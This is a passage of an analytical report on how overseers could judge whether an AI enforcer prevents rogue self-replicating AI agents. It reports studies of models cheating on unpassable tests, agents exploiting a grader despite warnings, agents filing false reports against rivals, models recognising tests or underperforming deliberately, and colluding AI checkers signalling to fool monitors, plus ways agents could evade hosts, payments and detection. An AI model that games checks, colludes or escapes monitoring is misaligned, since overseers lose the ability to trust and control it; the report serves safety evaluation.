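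Paralysis works as a stand-in for polio because a health worker can't tell by looking whether poliovirus caused it, so anyone who finds the other cases should find polio too. Forgotten agents would work as a stand-in only if they looked like rogue ones until somebody investigated. If rogue agents hid and forgotten agents didn't, an enforcer could find every forgotten agent and still miss all the rogue ones. The overseer would also need separate figures for each hosting company, or rogue agents could go undetected at one that never let the enforcer in, as polio did in Borno.

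Nobody has tried this, and the overseer would not know what rate to expect. Doctors learned from decades of records how often children develop paralysis without polio and how many polio infections occur for each child paralysed. No such records exist for rogue replication. Estimating the number of rogue agents prevented, the way Watson and colleagues estimated deaths, would require guessing how many people would have launched one, how many copies would have survived and how much harm each would have done.

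Pathogens also don't know that anyone is studying them. Viruses do adapt, as the Delta variant did when it partly evaded immunity, but only through mutation and selection. Poliovirus could not find out which Nigerian villages health workers visited and avoid them. But someone launching a rogue agent could look up which hosting companies an enforcer covers, and a capable agent might do so itself. If the agent learned what the enforcer's tests looked like, it could try to behave differently from them.

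Even a randomised trial would exaggerate what the enforcer had prevented if attackers moved from the protected hosting companies to the unprotected ones, as property crime seemed to move between streets in Bogotá. Vaccine trials, by contrast, usually underestimate what the vaccine prevents, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect an unvaccinated neighbour.

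## Can rogue AI agents be deterred, and by what?

An AI enforcer can take credit for a year without rogue replication only if it helped cause that result. If it did so by deterrence, it must have changed a decision by a person who releases replicating agents, a company that hosts them or supplies their language model, or an agent itself. A threat works only on those who know about it before they act, expect the enforcer to carry it out and would lose something they value. Denial requires none of these conditions, since a host that rejects a stolen payment card stops even an agent that has never heard of the enforcer and cannot feel fear.

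### People who release agents

People have money and freedom to lose, and research on policing suggests that the risk of capture deters some offenders. But first somebody has to connect the agent to the person behind it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to the rules that make banks identify their customers. They expect people to obstruct it, since even a careful user would rather not be held responsible for whatever an agent does, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a human identity. Even once identified, the person may live abroad or be unable to pay.

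Releasing an agent is so cheap that a small risk of a large fine may not deter it. Suppose a launch costs $20 and brings in $200 on average. A 1% chance of a $10,000 fine adds an average cost of $100, leaving a profit of $80. If denial also makes four launches in five fail, average revenue drops to $40 and the launcher can expect to lose $80. Denial without the fine would leave a profit of $20, so in this example launching is unprofitable only when both are in place.

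Some people would release an agent for reasons other than money, for example because they think a self-sustaining AI would be exciting to watch. Others would do it by accident, by leaving an agent running with access to their hosting account. A threat can't deter someone who never decided to release an agent, though it might persuade owners to cap their agents' spending beforehand.

### Companies that host or supply them

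Hosting companies, model suppliers and payment firms should be the easiest to deter, because they have known addresses and assets, and lawyers who tell them the penalties. A host that expects to pay for harm done from its servers has a reason to check its customers. Deterring a company therefore mostly leads it to deny rogue agents its services, which leaves the same kinds of records as other denial.

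The threat would usually have to come from a court or regulator, because an AI enforcer can't fine anyone. It might contribute evidence of which hosts ignored warnings. Some hosts would move to countries with weaker rules. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could limit this by attaching conditions to things companies can't easily do without, such as access to American customers.

### What an agent has to lose

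It is less obvious how to threaten an agent. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so fines and imprisonment may not deter them. Developers could try to give them these values, but an agent that cared about its own money might put it ahead of its owner's interests, and one that cared about its freedom might resist being switched off.

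Arbel and colleagues think agents can respond to penalties whether or not they are conscious. An agent with any goal needs money and computing power to pursue it, so a penalty that takes these away gives it a reason to behave. For this to work, the agent has to know about the penalty, and the penalty has to fall on the right agent.

The last condition is hard to meet when agents copy themselves. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing Anna for Betty's crime deters neither twin, and Anna will happily confess to it. Shutting down one copy of a rogue agent would likewise be a weak deterrent if the other copies share its goal and can still achieve it.

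The threat of removal could even encourage agents to copy themselves. Suppose an enforcer has an even chance of finding any given agent. A lone agent survives half the time. If there are five copies and the enforcer has to find each one separately, at least one survives 97% of the time. But if finding any copy leads the enforcer to all the others, for instance through a shared payment account, the copies survive only 3% of the time. An agent that understood this would have a reason not to copy itself. So if rogue agents can be deterred at all, it will probably be by an enforcer that traces all of an agent's copies, and crediting enforcers by the number of agents they remove doesn't reward that work.

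*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that agents with property have something to lose, but notes that a punished agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest company closes and reopens under another name. Arbel and colleagues would have AI agents act through registered companies, owned by people and run by AIs, whose assets a court could seize. A rogue replicator would not register voluntarily, so the scheme would affect it only if hosts refused to deal with unregistered agents, which would be denial rather than punishment.

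### Do warnings and penalties change what agents do?

Nobody has tested threats on rogue replicators, but researchers have tested them on ordinary agents, with mixed results. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so that any pass was a cheat. It cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. Ghosh then added one sentence to its instructions:

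| Added sentence | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the session for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The sentence that worked best didn't mention an observer. The model may have been following a rule it had just read rather than calculating its chance of being caught, and Ghosh says the data can't show which. In another test, the model was told that its session was recorded but that it also had a private, unrecorded tool. If fear of detection had been holding it back, we might expect it to cheat through the private tool. It cheated on only four tasks, and never through that tool. The experiment could have missed a moderate shift, but it would very probably have detected a return to the original level of cheating.

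This is encouraging for anyone who wants to stop ordinary agents from going rogue. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), one advantage of agents built to respect law is that they would comply even without sanctions. But an owner who wants an agent to replicate can leave the sentence out.

Penalties can also backfire. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant under a rule requiring environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when the rule was stated as a requirement with no penalty. When it was told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. The fine had turned compliance into a financial choice, and breaking the rule was the better deal because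 it saved $2,400 for certain at a low risk of losing the same amount. The model always obeyed when audits were likely and the fine was $7,200.

News about how other companies were treated also affected compliance. Under weak enforcement, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when it was told that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit reduced compliance, though the drop was statistically significant in only two of the 12 models. An enforcer might therefore deter more rogue agents by publicising its removals, as long as the agents it missed aren't publicised too.

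However, the company would have paid the fines in this experiment, not the agent. Okamoto and colleagues showed that some agents weigh penalties on behalf of the people they work for. This is a reason to threaten owners, but it is little evidence of whether penalties would deter an agent that works for nobody.

Experiments in which agents punish one another are less promising. In a public goods game, players decide how much play money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People give much more when players can pay to punish those who give little, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain among language models of any size tested. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let models choose whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Some came to cooperate almost fully, while models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation.

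Agents can also turn enforcement against their competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran simulated markets in which half the agents misbehaved and any report permanently removed the agent it named. The bad agents filed false reports, and in two of the three simulations good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Keeping a record of each agent's reliability, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports, made the system much harder to abuse. An AI enforcer that acted on tips from other agents would need similar safeguards, or legitimate agents would risk removal as much as rogue ones.

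### The warning that agents took for a bluff

A threat failed to deter AI agents in a Google DeepMind study published in 2026. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents running the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model worked on 71 mathematics problems. The agents were warned in their instructions that any attempt to get around the checking system would be detected and earn "zero credit". The agents could post on a message board, write to one another privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library.

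After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. That agent's fake proofs went into the library, where other agents learned the method, and within another 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems counted as solved.

DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters, 9% of the total, ignored the warning and cheated. Converts, another 5%, held back at first and then joined in. Whistleblowers, 24%, refused to cheat and protested or reported the flaw. The other 62% never found out about the flaw.

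Some agents decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff when they saw fake proofs accepted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, only the grader enforced the warning, and the cheating agents had fooled it. Each problem also closed permanently once an answer was accepted, so honest agents watched the supply of problems run out. Whistleblowers complained to a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring, and they could not remove a false proof or punish its author.

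The penalty was weak even for an agent that believed it would be enforced. An agent that couldn't solve a problem would get zero credit anyway, so it risked nothing by cheating. Removal may likewise fail to deter a rogue agent that expects its owner to switch it off if it stays where it is.

The 14% of agents that cheated understates how tempting the exploit was, because most agents didn't know about it. Of the 38 that did, 14 cheated, or about 37%. These shares may not apply to other groups of agents, because all 100 ran on the same model and could see one another's work, which makes the run closer to one observation than to 100. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely but doesn't show how much the shares varied.

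The run also cannot show how many agents the warning deterred, because that would require a comparison with agents who received no warning. 24 agents knew how to cheat and refused, and the warning may have been one of their reasons, so The Next Web may be wrong to conclude that it failed entirely. The agents were honest for the first 57 minutes, but this isn't evidence that the warning worked, because none of them had found the flaw yet.

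The run does show that a threat can stop deterring agents within half an hour if they can see others ignore it safely. In Ghosh's experiment the agent worked alone and never saw a cheat go unpunished, which may be part of why notices alone worked so well there. Rogue agents that exchanged messages would be more like the swarm.

### Where denial can work

Denial can work if each copy of a rogue agent produces, on average, fewer than one further copy before it is shut down, even if some attempts succeed. Suppose each copy would otherwise start three more, and the host, the model supplier and the payment company would each independently block half of all attempts.

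| Checks the agent must pass | New copies per copy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Numbers triple each generation |
| One | 1.5 | Numbers grow by half each generation |
| Two | 0.75 | The family dies out after about 4 agents on average |
| Three | 0.375 | The family dies out after about 1.6 agents on average |

Three mediocre checks can together end an outbreak that any one of them would only slow, but an agent that can avoid two of them is still dangerous.

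Hosting companies contribute mostly by checking identities and limiting new accounts. Agents can avoid strict hosts by renting computers through services designed to run without a central company.

Model suppliers are a strong point of control over text-file agents. A supplier could block an account whose requests look like those of a replicating agent. The agent might then divide its work into requests that each look harmless, switch to another supplier, or move to a freely downloadable model. Downloadable models used to be too weak for long tasks, but the gap has narrowed. In tests by Air and colleagues, an agent running one such model, Qwen 3.6, copied itself to computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Anyone trying to shut down an agent spread across those countries would have to deal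 with four legal systems.

Payment companies can demand identification from accounts that behave like software. This works slowly because an agent on a free plan has few bills at first, and an agent paid in cryptocurrency may never need a card. An agent can also split its money among copies of itself. If it can pay for 500 million tokens (the word fragments suppliers charge for), it could fund 100 copies with 5 million tokens each instead of a single copy, so that freezing one account would barely affect the group.

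An agent that breaks into other people's machines avoids all three checks, so the remaining check is those machines' security. The success rate of the best models in these replication tests rose from 6% to 81% in a year, but the target computers had weak defences. The Decoder reports that the researchers think hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. O'Reilly, the security specialist quoted by Futurism, thought that even a medium level of monitoring would make the results look far less frightening. Such defences would also protect against human hackers, so many companies will want them whether or not rogue agents appear.

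### Could partial suppression breed resistance?

Shutting down most rogue agents but not all of them could favor the ones that hide best, just as doctors worry that antibiotics that kill most but not all of an infection will leave the most resistant bacteria to multiply. The agents' copies would vary, since an agent can rewrite the files that define it, and the survivors would be copied again. They might also improve faster than bacteria, whose mutations are random. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* describes a test by Zhou and Freeman in which each new instance of a model inherited notes on what its predecessors had tried.

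Suppose 1,000 rogue agents are running, and ten of them hide well. Each week an enforcer removes 90% of the ordinary agents and 10% of the hidden ones, and then the survivors double.

| Week | Agents at the start | Removals that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 892 |
| 4 | 66 | 13 |
| 9 | 1,102 | 110 |

In week 4 the enforcer appears to have almost won. By week 9 there are more rogue agents than at the beginning, nearly all of them the hidden kind, and the enforcer reports about an eighth as many removals as in the first week. An overseer who treats few removals as a sign of successful prevention would be badly misled.

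Even so, the enforcer has not increased the number of hidden agents in this example. Without enforcement, they would have doubled every week and reached 2,560 by week 9, alongside about 250,000 ordinary ones. Partial suppression makes things worse only if the two kinds compete for something scarce, such as free hosting accounts or people who fall for simple scams. If there were room for only 1,000 agents in total, the ordinary ones would have kept the hidden ones to about ten, and removing the ordinary ones would have let the hidden ones multiply. Agents may also have to do less damage to stay hidden, because an enforcer that finds agents by the damage they do will tend to leave those that do little.

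Selection is a more serious problem for deterrence. Agents that heed a threat don't copy themselves, so only those that ignore it leave descendants. After a few generations, nearly every agent still replicating would come from a line that ignored threats, however well the threat had worked on the first agents.

The best way to counter evasion is to act before there is a population. Suppose one copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it evade the enforcer. If the enforcer eliminates a family at 50 copies, the chance that the family has already produced such a copy is about 0.5%. At 20,000 copies, the chance is 86%. Using several different checks also helps, just as treating tuberculosis with several drugs at once does. A copy that can fool a host's identity check still has to find a way to pay.

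But early suppression requires the enforcer to notice the first few copies, which are the hardest to find. It also doesn't protect against a person who patiently develops a resistant agent in private and then releases it.

Cutting off the easiest sources of money and securing the least protected machines seems a safer way to get most of the benefit that some people see in letting a few clumsy replicators run. Those replicators would use up the same resources and give defenders practice before a more capable agent arrived, but defenders can also practise on closed test networks.

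### What an enforcer could plausibly prevent now

For the next year or so, the most plausible form of quiet prevention is for hosts, model suppliers and payment companies to refuse service to rogue agents. Text-file agents depend on all three, and the companies can use existing anti-fraud methods, which work regardless of what the agent wants or believes. People who release agents for profit could plausibly be deterred wherever hosts verify identity, and threatening careless companies with liability would lead more of them to verify it.

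An enforcer's claim to have deterred rogue agents themselves would deserve much more suspicion. Agents that still answer to an owner do respond to rules and warnings, and a sentence in their instructions may keep some of them from ever replicating, but the credit for that would belong mainly to whoever wrote the sentence.

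## When no rogue agents are found, how can one tell success from blindness or luck?

If an AI enforcer reports no rogue agents for a year, the report alone doesn't show why. The enforcer may have prevented every attempt at rogue replication, or it may have had nothing to prevent, because nobody tried or because no agent could yet keep its copies running. It may also have missed rogue agents, or found some and concealed them, perhaps because of a fault in its training.

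An overseer can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, to work out how much a report of zero rogue agents should change the odds between two explanations. The rule multiplies those odds by the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If both explanations make a report of zero almost certain, this ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. An overseer who thought prevention twice as likely as blindness on 1 January should still think so on 31 December.

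Finding no rogue agents does rule out some possibilities. If ten rogue agents had been running, and an honest enforcer had a 60% chance of finding each one, it would have missed all ten only about once in 10,000 years. The overseer can therefore conclude that there were few rogue agents, or that the enforcer was bad at finding them or dishonest, but can't tell which.

A lack of reports is better evidence when many people could have noticed something to report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR agreed, and counted the lack of public reports as part of the evidence. Opus 4.6 had many users, so somebody would probably have noticed if it could do such research alone. A rogue agent that pays its bills and disturbs nobody doesn't have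 many users who could notice it, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that no such agent exists.

### Claims that a quiet year can't refute

Computer security has long had this problem. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the fact that people can observe a break-in but can't observe that a system is secure, since a break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

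So nobody can prove a defence unnecessary. To refute the claim that every network without a certain enforcer is insecure, someone would have to find a secure network without it, and no observation could show that a network is secure. The milder claim that the enforcer improves security is almost as hard to refute. If networks with and without the enforcer have the same record, its seller can use any of the replies that Herley describes. A voyage with lifeboats is just like one without them unless the ship sinks. That year, attackers may have had an easier way in. Or the attack may be so rare, say one victim per million users a year, that a fair comparison would take millions of users and several years. An overseer can't dismiss these replies, because any of them may be true.

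As a result, defences accumulate. People add them in response to new attacks, and no evidence can ever justify removing one. Herley found no organisation that backed the usual password advice with evidence of better outcomes, and following all of it can be impossible. Someone with 100 accounts who used a different random password of moderate strength for each would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. An overseer who accepted that every enforcer on offer was necessary would likewise keep paying for more, with no way to rank them.

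Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, "This enforcer makes the network safer" could become "if somebody opens an account here with a stolen card and starts a self-copying agent, the enforcer will report it within a day at least eight times in ten". A series of failures would refute the second claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) likewise argues that claims about security should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical proofs do.

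AI companies seldom make claims of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outside evaluators are preparing to audit safety claims that the companies haven't stated in a way that can be cleanly verified or falsified.

Herley's argument depends on leaving the time period open, so it doesn't rule out an upper limit on how often a network hosted rogue agents last year. An overseer can calculate that limit if it knows how good the enforcer is at finding rogue agents. The limit would be useful even without proof that the network will never host one.

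### Guns in the luggage

Airports have the same problem. A baggage screener may work for years without seeing a bomb, so an excellent screener and a careless one would both have a record of finding none. Many airports therefore use software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat, then reveals that it was fake.

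Covert testers go further by carrying imitation weapons through the checkpoint, which also tests the metal detectors and body searches. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. American screeners had found 2,212 firearms in carry-on bags the year before, but that count was little help in estimating how much they missed.

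False images may also keep screeners alert. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Training could have a similar effect on a language model used as an enforcer. If nearly all the agents in its training examples were harmless, it could learn to call every agent harmless, because that answer would usually have been correct.

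The overseer might test an AI enforcer by opening an ordinary account at a hosting company, having an agent install a copy of itself on a second server, and seeing whether the enforcer reports it. The agent would need a fixed limit on its copies and a date on which they all shut down, or the test could turn into real rogue replication. Someone at the hosting company would also need a sealed list of the tests, so that staff didn't waste time investigating one.

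In the closest equivalent so far, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, to test the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models. This is reassuring only as long as models have to do their planning where a monitor can read it.

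### What 18 out of 20 would show

Suppose an overseer hides 20 planted agents and the enforcer finds 18. An enforcer that finds only half of rogue agents would find at least 18 about once in 5,000 such tests, and one bad enough to miss every rogue agent for a year would do much worse. The result is therefore very strong evidence that the enforcer is not blind, at least to agents like the planted ones.

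We can apply Bayes' rule to this with invented starting probabilities. For simplicity, we assume the enforcer is good at finding rogue agents unless blindness explains why it reported none. We also assume that an enforcer that conceals rogue agents can recognise the tests, so it reports those as a good enforcer would.

| Explanation | At the start | After a quiet year | After finding 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
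| It prevented the attempts | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| Nobody tried or was able to | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| It missed them | 25% | 25% | almost 0% |
| It concealed them | 5% | 5% | 7% |

The quiet year doesn't change the probabilities, and the tests almost rule out blindness. But prevention is still four-thirds as likely as a lack of attempts, just as it was at the start. The tests can't show whether the enforcer deterred anybody, because an enforcer can be very good at finding agents on a network that no one ever wanted to attack. To separate prevention from luck, the overseer would need evidence about attempts, such as a comparison of areas with and without the enforcer.

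The overseer also shouldn't rely too heavily on the 90% score. With only 20 tests, an enforcer's true detection sensitivity (the share of real rogue agents it would find) could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

### How many rogue agents could a clean record hide?

Once the overseer has estimated the enforcer's sensitivity, it can use a report of zero to set an upper limit on how often rogue agents appear. Let *r* be the chance that a rogue agent appears in one area in one month, *s* the enforcer's sensitivity, and *n* the number of area-months it has watched. The enforcer finds a rogue agent in any one area-month with probability *rs*, so the chance that it finds none in *n* area-months is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*nrs*) when *rs* is small.

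The usual 95% limit is the highest value of *r* that would leave a 5% chance of finding nothing. This happens when *nrs* is about 3, so the limit is about 3/(*ns*). Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a side effect, usually setting *s* to 1.

Suppose an enforcer watches 50 hosting companies for a year, or 600 area-months, and would find 60% of rogue agents. If it finds none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/(600 × 0.6), or 0.83% per area-month. The enforcer therefore can't rule out a rate of about five rogue agents a year across the 50 companies.

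| Sensitivity | Upper limit per area-month | Rogue agents a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 3 |
| 60% | 0.83% | 5 |
| 10% | 5% | 30 |
| 0% | none | no limit |

This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number may well be zero. The overseer can make a slightly stronger claim about the past year. If there had been four rogue agents, the chance of missing all of them would have been only 2.6%, so there were probably no more than three.

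An enforcer that can't report how likely it is to detect a rogue agent can't put an upper limit on how many exist, no matter how many months pass without a detection. Polio programmes avoid this problem by also counting cases of paralysis with other causes, which shows whether their surveillance is sensitive enough to detect polio.

The number of area-months matters just as much. Santoro points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars because somebody records the miles, but in nearly every other field they have only a count of harms. No one keeps a similar record for AI agents, so an enforcer that lost access to half of a company's servers in March could keep reporting zero rogue agents until December.

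Gaps like that can last for months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report of that name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

### A search that missed something

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one report of zero that was wrong and another that deserves more trust. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, from tests that also had internet access.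 They contained a fourth incident, from January.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The four incidents served as an unplanned test of the search, and finding them makes the absence of a fifth more believable. But four is a small sample, and a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like before it designed the search, and all four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a mistake had connected the model to the open internet. The search could be much worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

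### Why more quiet months may not help

The formula for the upper limit treats every area-month as an independent chance to find a rogue agent. This would be roughly right if an enforcer with 60% sensitivity had a 60% chance of detecting each new agent. But it might instead always detect six out of ten kinds of rogue agent and never detect the other four. Monitoring for longer would then provide no evidence about those four kinds, nor would adding more copies of the enforcer, since every copy shares the same weaknesses.

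The areas may also be less separate than they look. If 50 hosting companies all rely on one fraud-detection service, an agent that gets past it may appear at all of them. In the extreme case, the 50 companies count as only one area watched for 12 months, and the upper limit rises from 0.83% to roughly 40% a month.

Anthropic's argument about its own models raises a similar question. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, is unlikely. One route to harm it considers is a model copying itself out of the company and running unsupervised. Part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, and that monitors would probably catch at least one. If monitors had a 60% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, they would have a 99% chance of catching at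 least one of five. But the attempts may not be independent, because a model that had found a way to fool the monitors would probably use it every time.

The limit applies only to the conditions under which the enforcer was watching. Attackers change their methods and models improve, so the overseer can't assume that next year's rate will be below last year's limit.

This calculation is impractical for rare catastrophes. Suppose an overseer wants to show that the chance of rogue agents causing a worldwide disaster is below one in 10,000 a year. With only one world to watch, it gets one observation a year. At a sensitivity of 60%, it would need 50,000 quiet years. It would instead have to break the disaster into steps, such as escaping, finding money and spreading unnoticed, and test how hard each one is.

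### When an enforcer recognises the test

All of this assumes the enforcer treats a planted agent as it would a real one. Airport screeners can't easily tell a fake image from a real one before they press the button, but an AI model may be better at guessing. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen models recognise tests and change their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers believe, and admits that it measures this imperfectly. Models might also do badly on purpose, for example to look less dangerous so that they are monitored less.

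METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the tests for misalignment were, and such tests would be less sensitive if the model recognized that it was being tested.

Recognising only some of the tests could badly inflate an enforcer's score. Suppose an enforcer recognises four in five tests, and finds 95% of the agents it recognises as tests but only 30% of all others. It will find 82% of the planted agents, so the overseer will put the upper limit in the earlier example at 0.61% per area-month. But the enforcer's sensitivity to real rogue agents is 30%, so the limit should be 1.67%.

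The enforcer in this example need not be deceptive. The overseer may have built every planted agent from the same template, or opened all the accounts from the same office, and training may have taught the enforcer to look for those features. An overseer who copied the enforcers that scored best on planted tests would also spread any ability to recognise those tests, much as copying the enforcers with the most removals spreads delay.

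The overseer could make the tests harder to recognise by having several outside teams build them and basing them on real incidents. It could also vary how realistic they are. If the enforcer finds 95% of the crude imitations and 50% of the careful ones, its sensitivity to real rogue agents is probably closer to 50%, or lower still. This wouldn't work if the enforcer recognised even the best imitations as tests, and the overseer might not know that it did.

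### When AI monitors shield other AIs

If an AI enforcer runs on the same language model as the agents it is looking for, the two may share blind spots, so that what seems harmless to the agent also seems harmless to the enforcer. A more unusual danger is that the enforcer could recognise a rogue agent and protect it.

Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a version of this problem in 2023. They had one copy of GPT-4 write computer programs while another copy checked the programs for hidden flaws. They could quickly catch a checker that approved everything by mixing deliberately flawed programs into its work. But the two copies could collude to pass this test if the writer marked its own flawed programs with a subtle signal. The checker would then report the planted flaws and approve the marked programs. The researchers tried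 to break such signals by having a weaker, more trustworthy model alter the programs before the checker saw them.

An enforcer on the open internet would be harder to control in this way, because it has to examine agents as they are. The overseer could use enforcers from different developers on the same network and look for agents that only some of them report. It could also compare their reports with records that no language model produces, such as hosting bills.

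Copies of a model may not shield one another by default. In the Google DeepMind run, most of the agents that knew how to cheat protested or reported the flaw instead, even though the cheaters were copies of the same model. But those agents were competing for a shrinking supply of problems, which gave them a grievance against the cheaters that an enforcer would not have against a rogue agent.

### Low risk, but little credit for the safeguards

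METR considered a similar set of explanations when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report*. No Anthropic model was known to have caused a catastrophe through misalignment. The company's safeguards might have prevented one, its training might have produced models that wouldn't attempt one, or the models might have been unable to cause one. Its monitors might also have missed some of the warning signs. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training.

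They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it required no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. The review criticises Anthropic, so the veto probably didn't soften it much. It is still a best guess by people who couldn't inspect the monitoring themselves.

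If they are right, Anthropic's safeguards deserve little credit for the absence of a catastrophe so far. The safeguards may still be worth having in case they are needed later. But a record that depends on what models can't do becomes less reassuring each time the models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much greater access, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

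If an AI enforcer reported no rogue replication in 2026, that would probably be due more to the limits of current agents than to anything the enforcer did. No self-sustaining population of rogue agents is publicly known anywhere, including on the many networks that had no enforcer.

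## How much replication was prevented, and which enforcer deserves the credit?

Planted tests can't show how many rogue agents would have appeared without the enforcer. An overseer can try to estimate that number by comparing places with and without the enforcer. If several enforcers were active, the overseer also has to decide how much credit each should get for the replication prevented.

It is easiest to count in outbreaks. An outbreak is one rogue agent that starts running, together with all the copies descended from it.

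### Introducing an enforcer in random order

Suppose 40 hosting companies agree to use an AI enforcer. The overseer draws lots to decide which ten install it each quarter. In the first quarter, the overseer can compare ten protected companies with 30 that are still waiting. In the second it can compare 20 with 20, and in the third 30 with ten. By the fourth quarter every company has the enforcer, so none are left to compare against. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Drawing lots keeps the most frequently attacked companies from all going first. A general rise in attempts, perhaps after the release of a more capable model, should affect the protected and waiting companies alike.

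Such trials are harder to run than they sound. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, interviewed researchers who had run six of them in health care. In one Zambian trial, the teams that trained clinics had to keep supporting the early ones while new ones joined, so they had less and less time for each. The organisers of a health insurance scheme in Burkina Faso kept improving their publicity during the trial, so later villages received a slightly different programme. A Scottish team avoided such changes by writing down in advance what it would do at each stage. The developer of an AI enforcer would also be tempted to make improvements during a trial, since it could update the software overnight, but then the trial would not measure either version properly.

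Deterrence may also take time to build, because attackers first have to learn that the enforcer is there. Chen, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions*, showed that assuming a constant effect can bias an analysis when the effect depends on how long the treatment has been in place. If an enforcer prevents one outbreak in its first quarter at a company and three in each later quarter, an average weighted toward first quarters will undervalue it.

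### The displacement trap

A random order doesn't help if rogue agents move to hosting companies the enforcer doesn't cover. Suppose two groups of companies would each have eight outbreaks without an enforcer. When the enforcer covers the first group, that group has three outbreaks and the second has 12. Comparing the groups suggests that the enforcer prevents 12 − 3 = 9 outbreaks. But the two groups would have 16 outbreaks in total without it and have 15 with it, so it prevents only one. Of the five outbreaks that disappear from the covered group, four move to the other.

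Comparing the two groups can also understate how much the enforcer prevented. If attackers can't tell which companies have the enforcer, they may avoid both groups, as car thieves seem to have done when some owners installed hidden trackers. Suppose the groups would have had 16 outbreaks in total without the enforcer, but with it the covered group has two and the uncovered group has three. The enforcer has prevented 11 outbreaks, although the groups differ by only one.

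| | Covered group | Uncovered group | Apparent gain | True gain |
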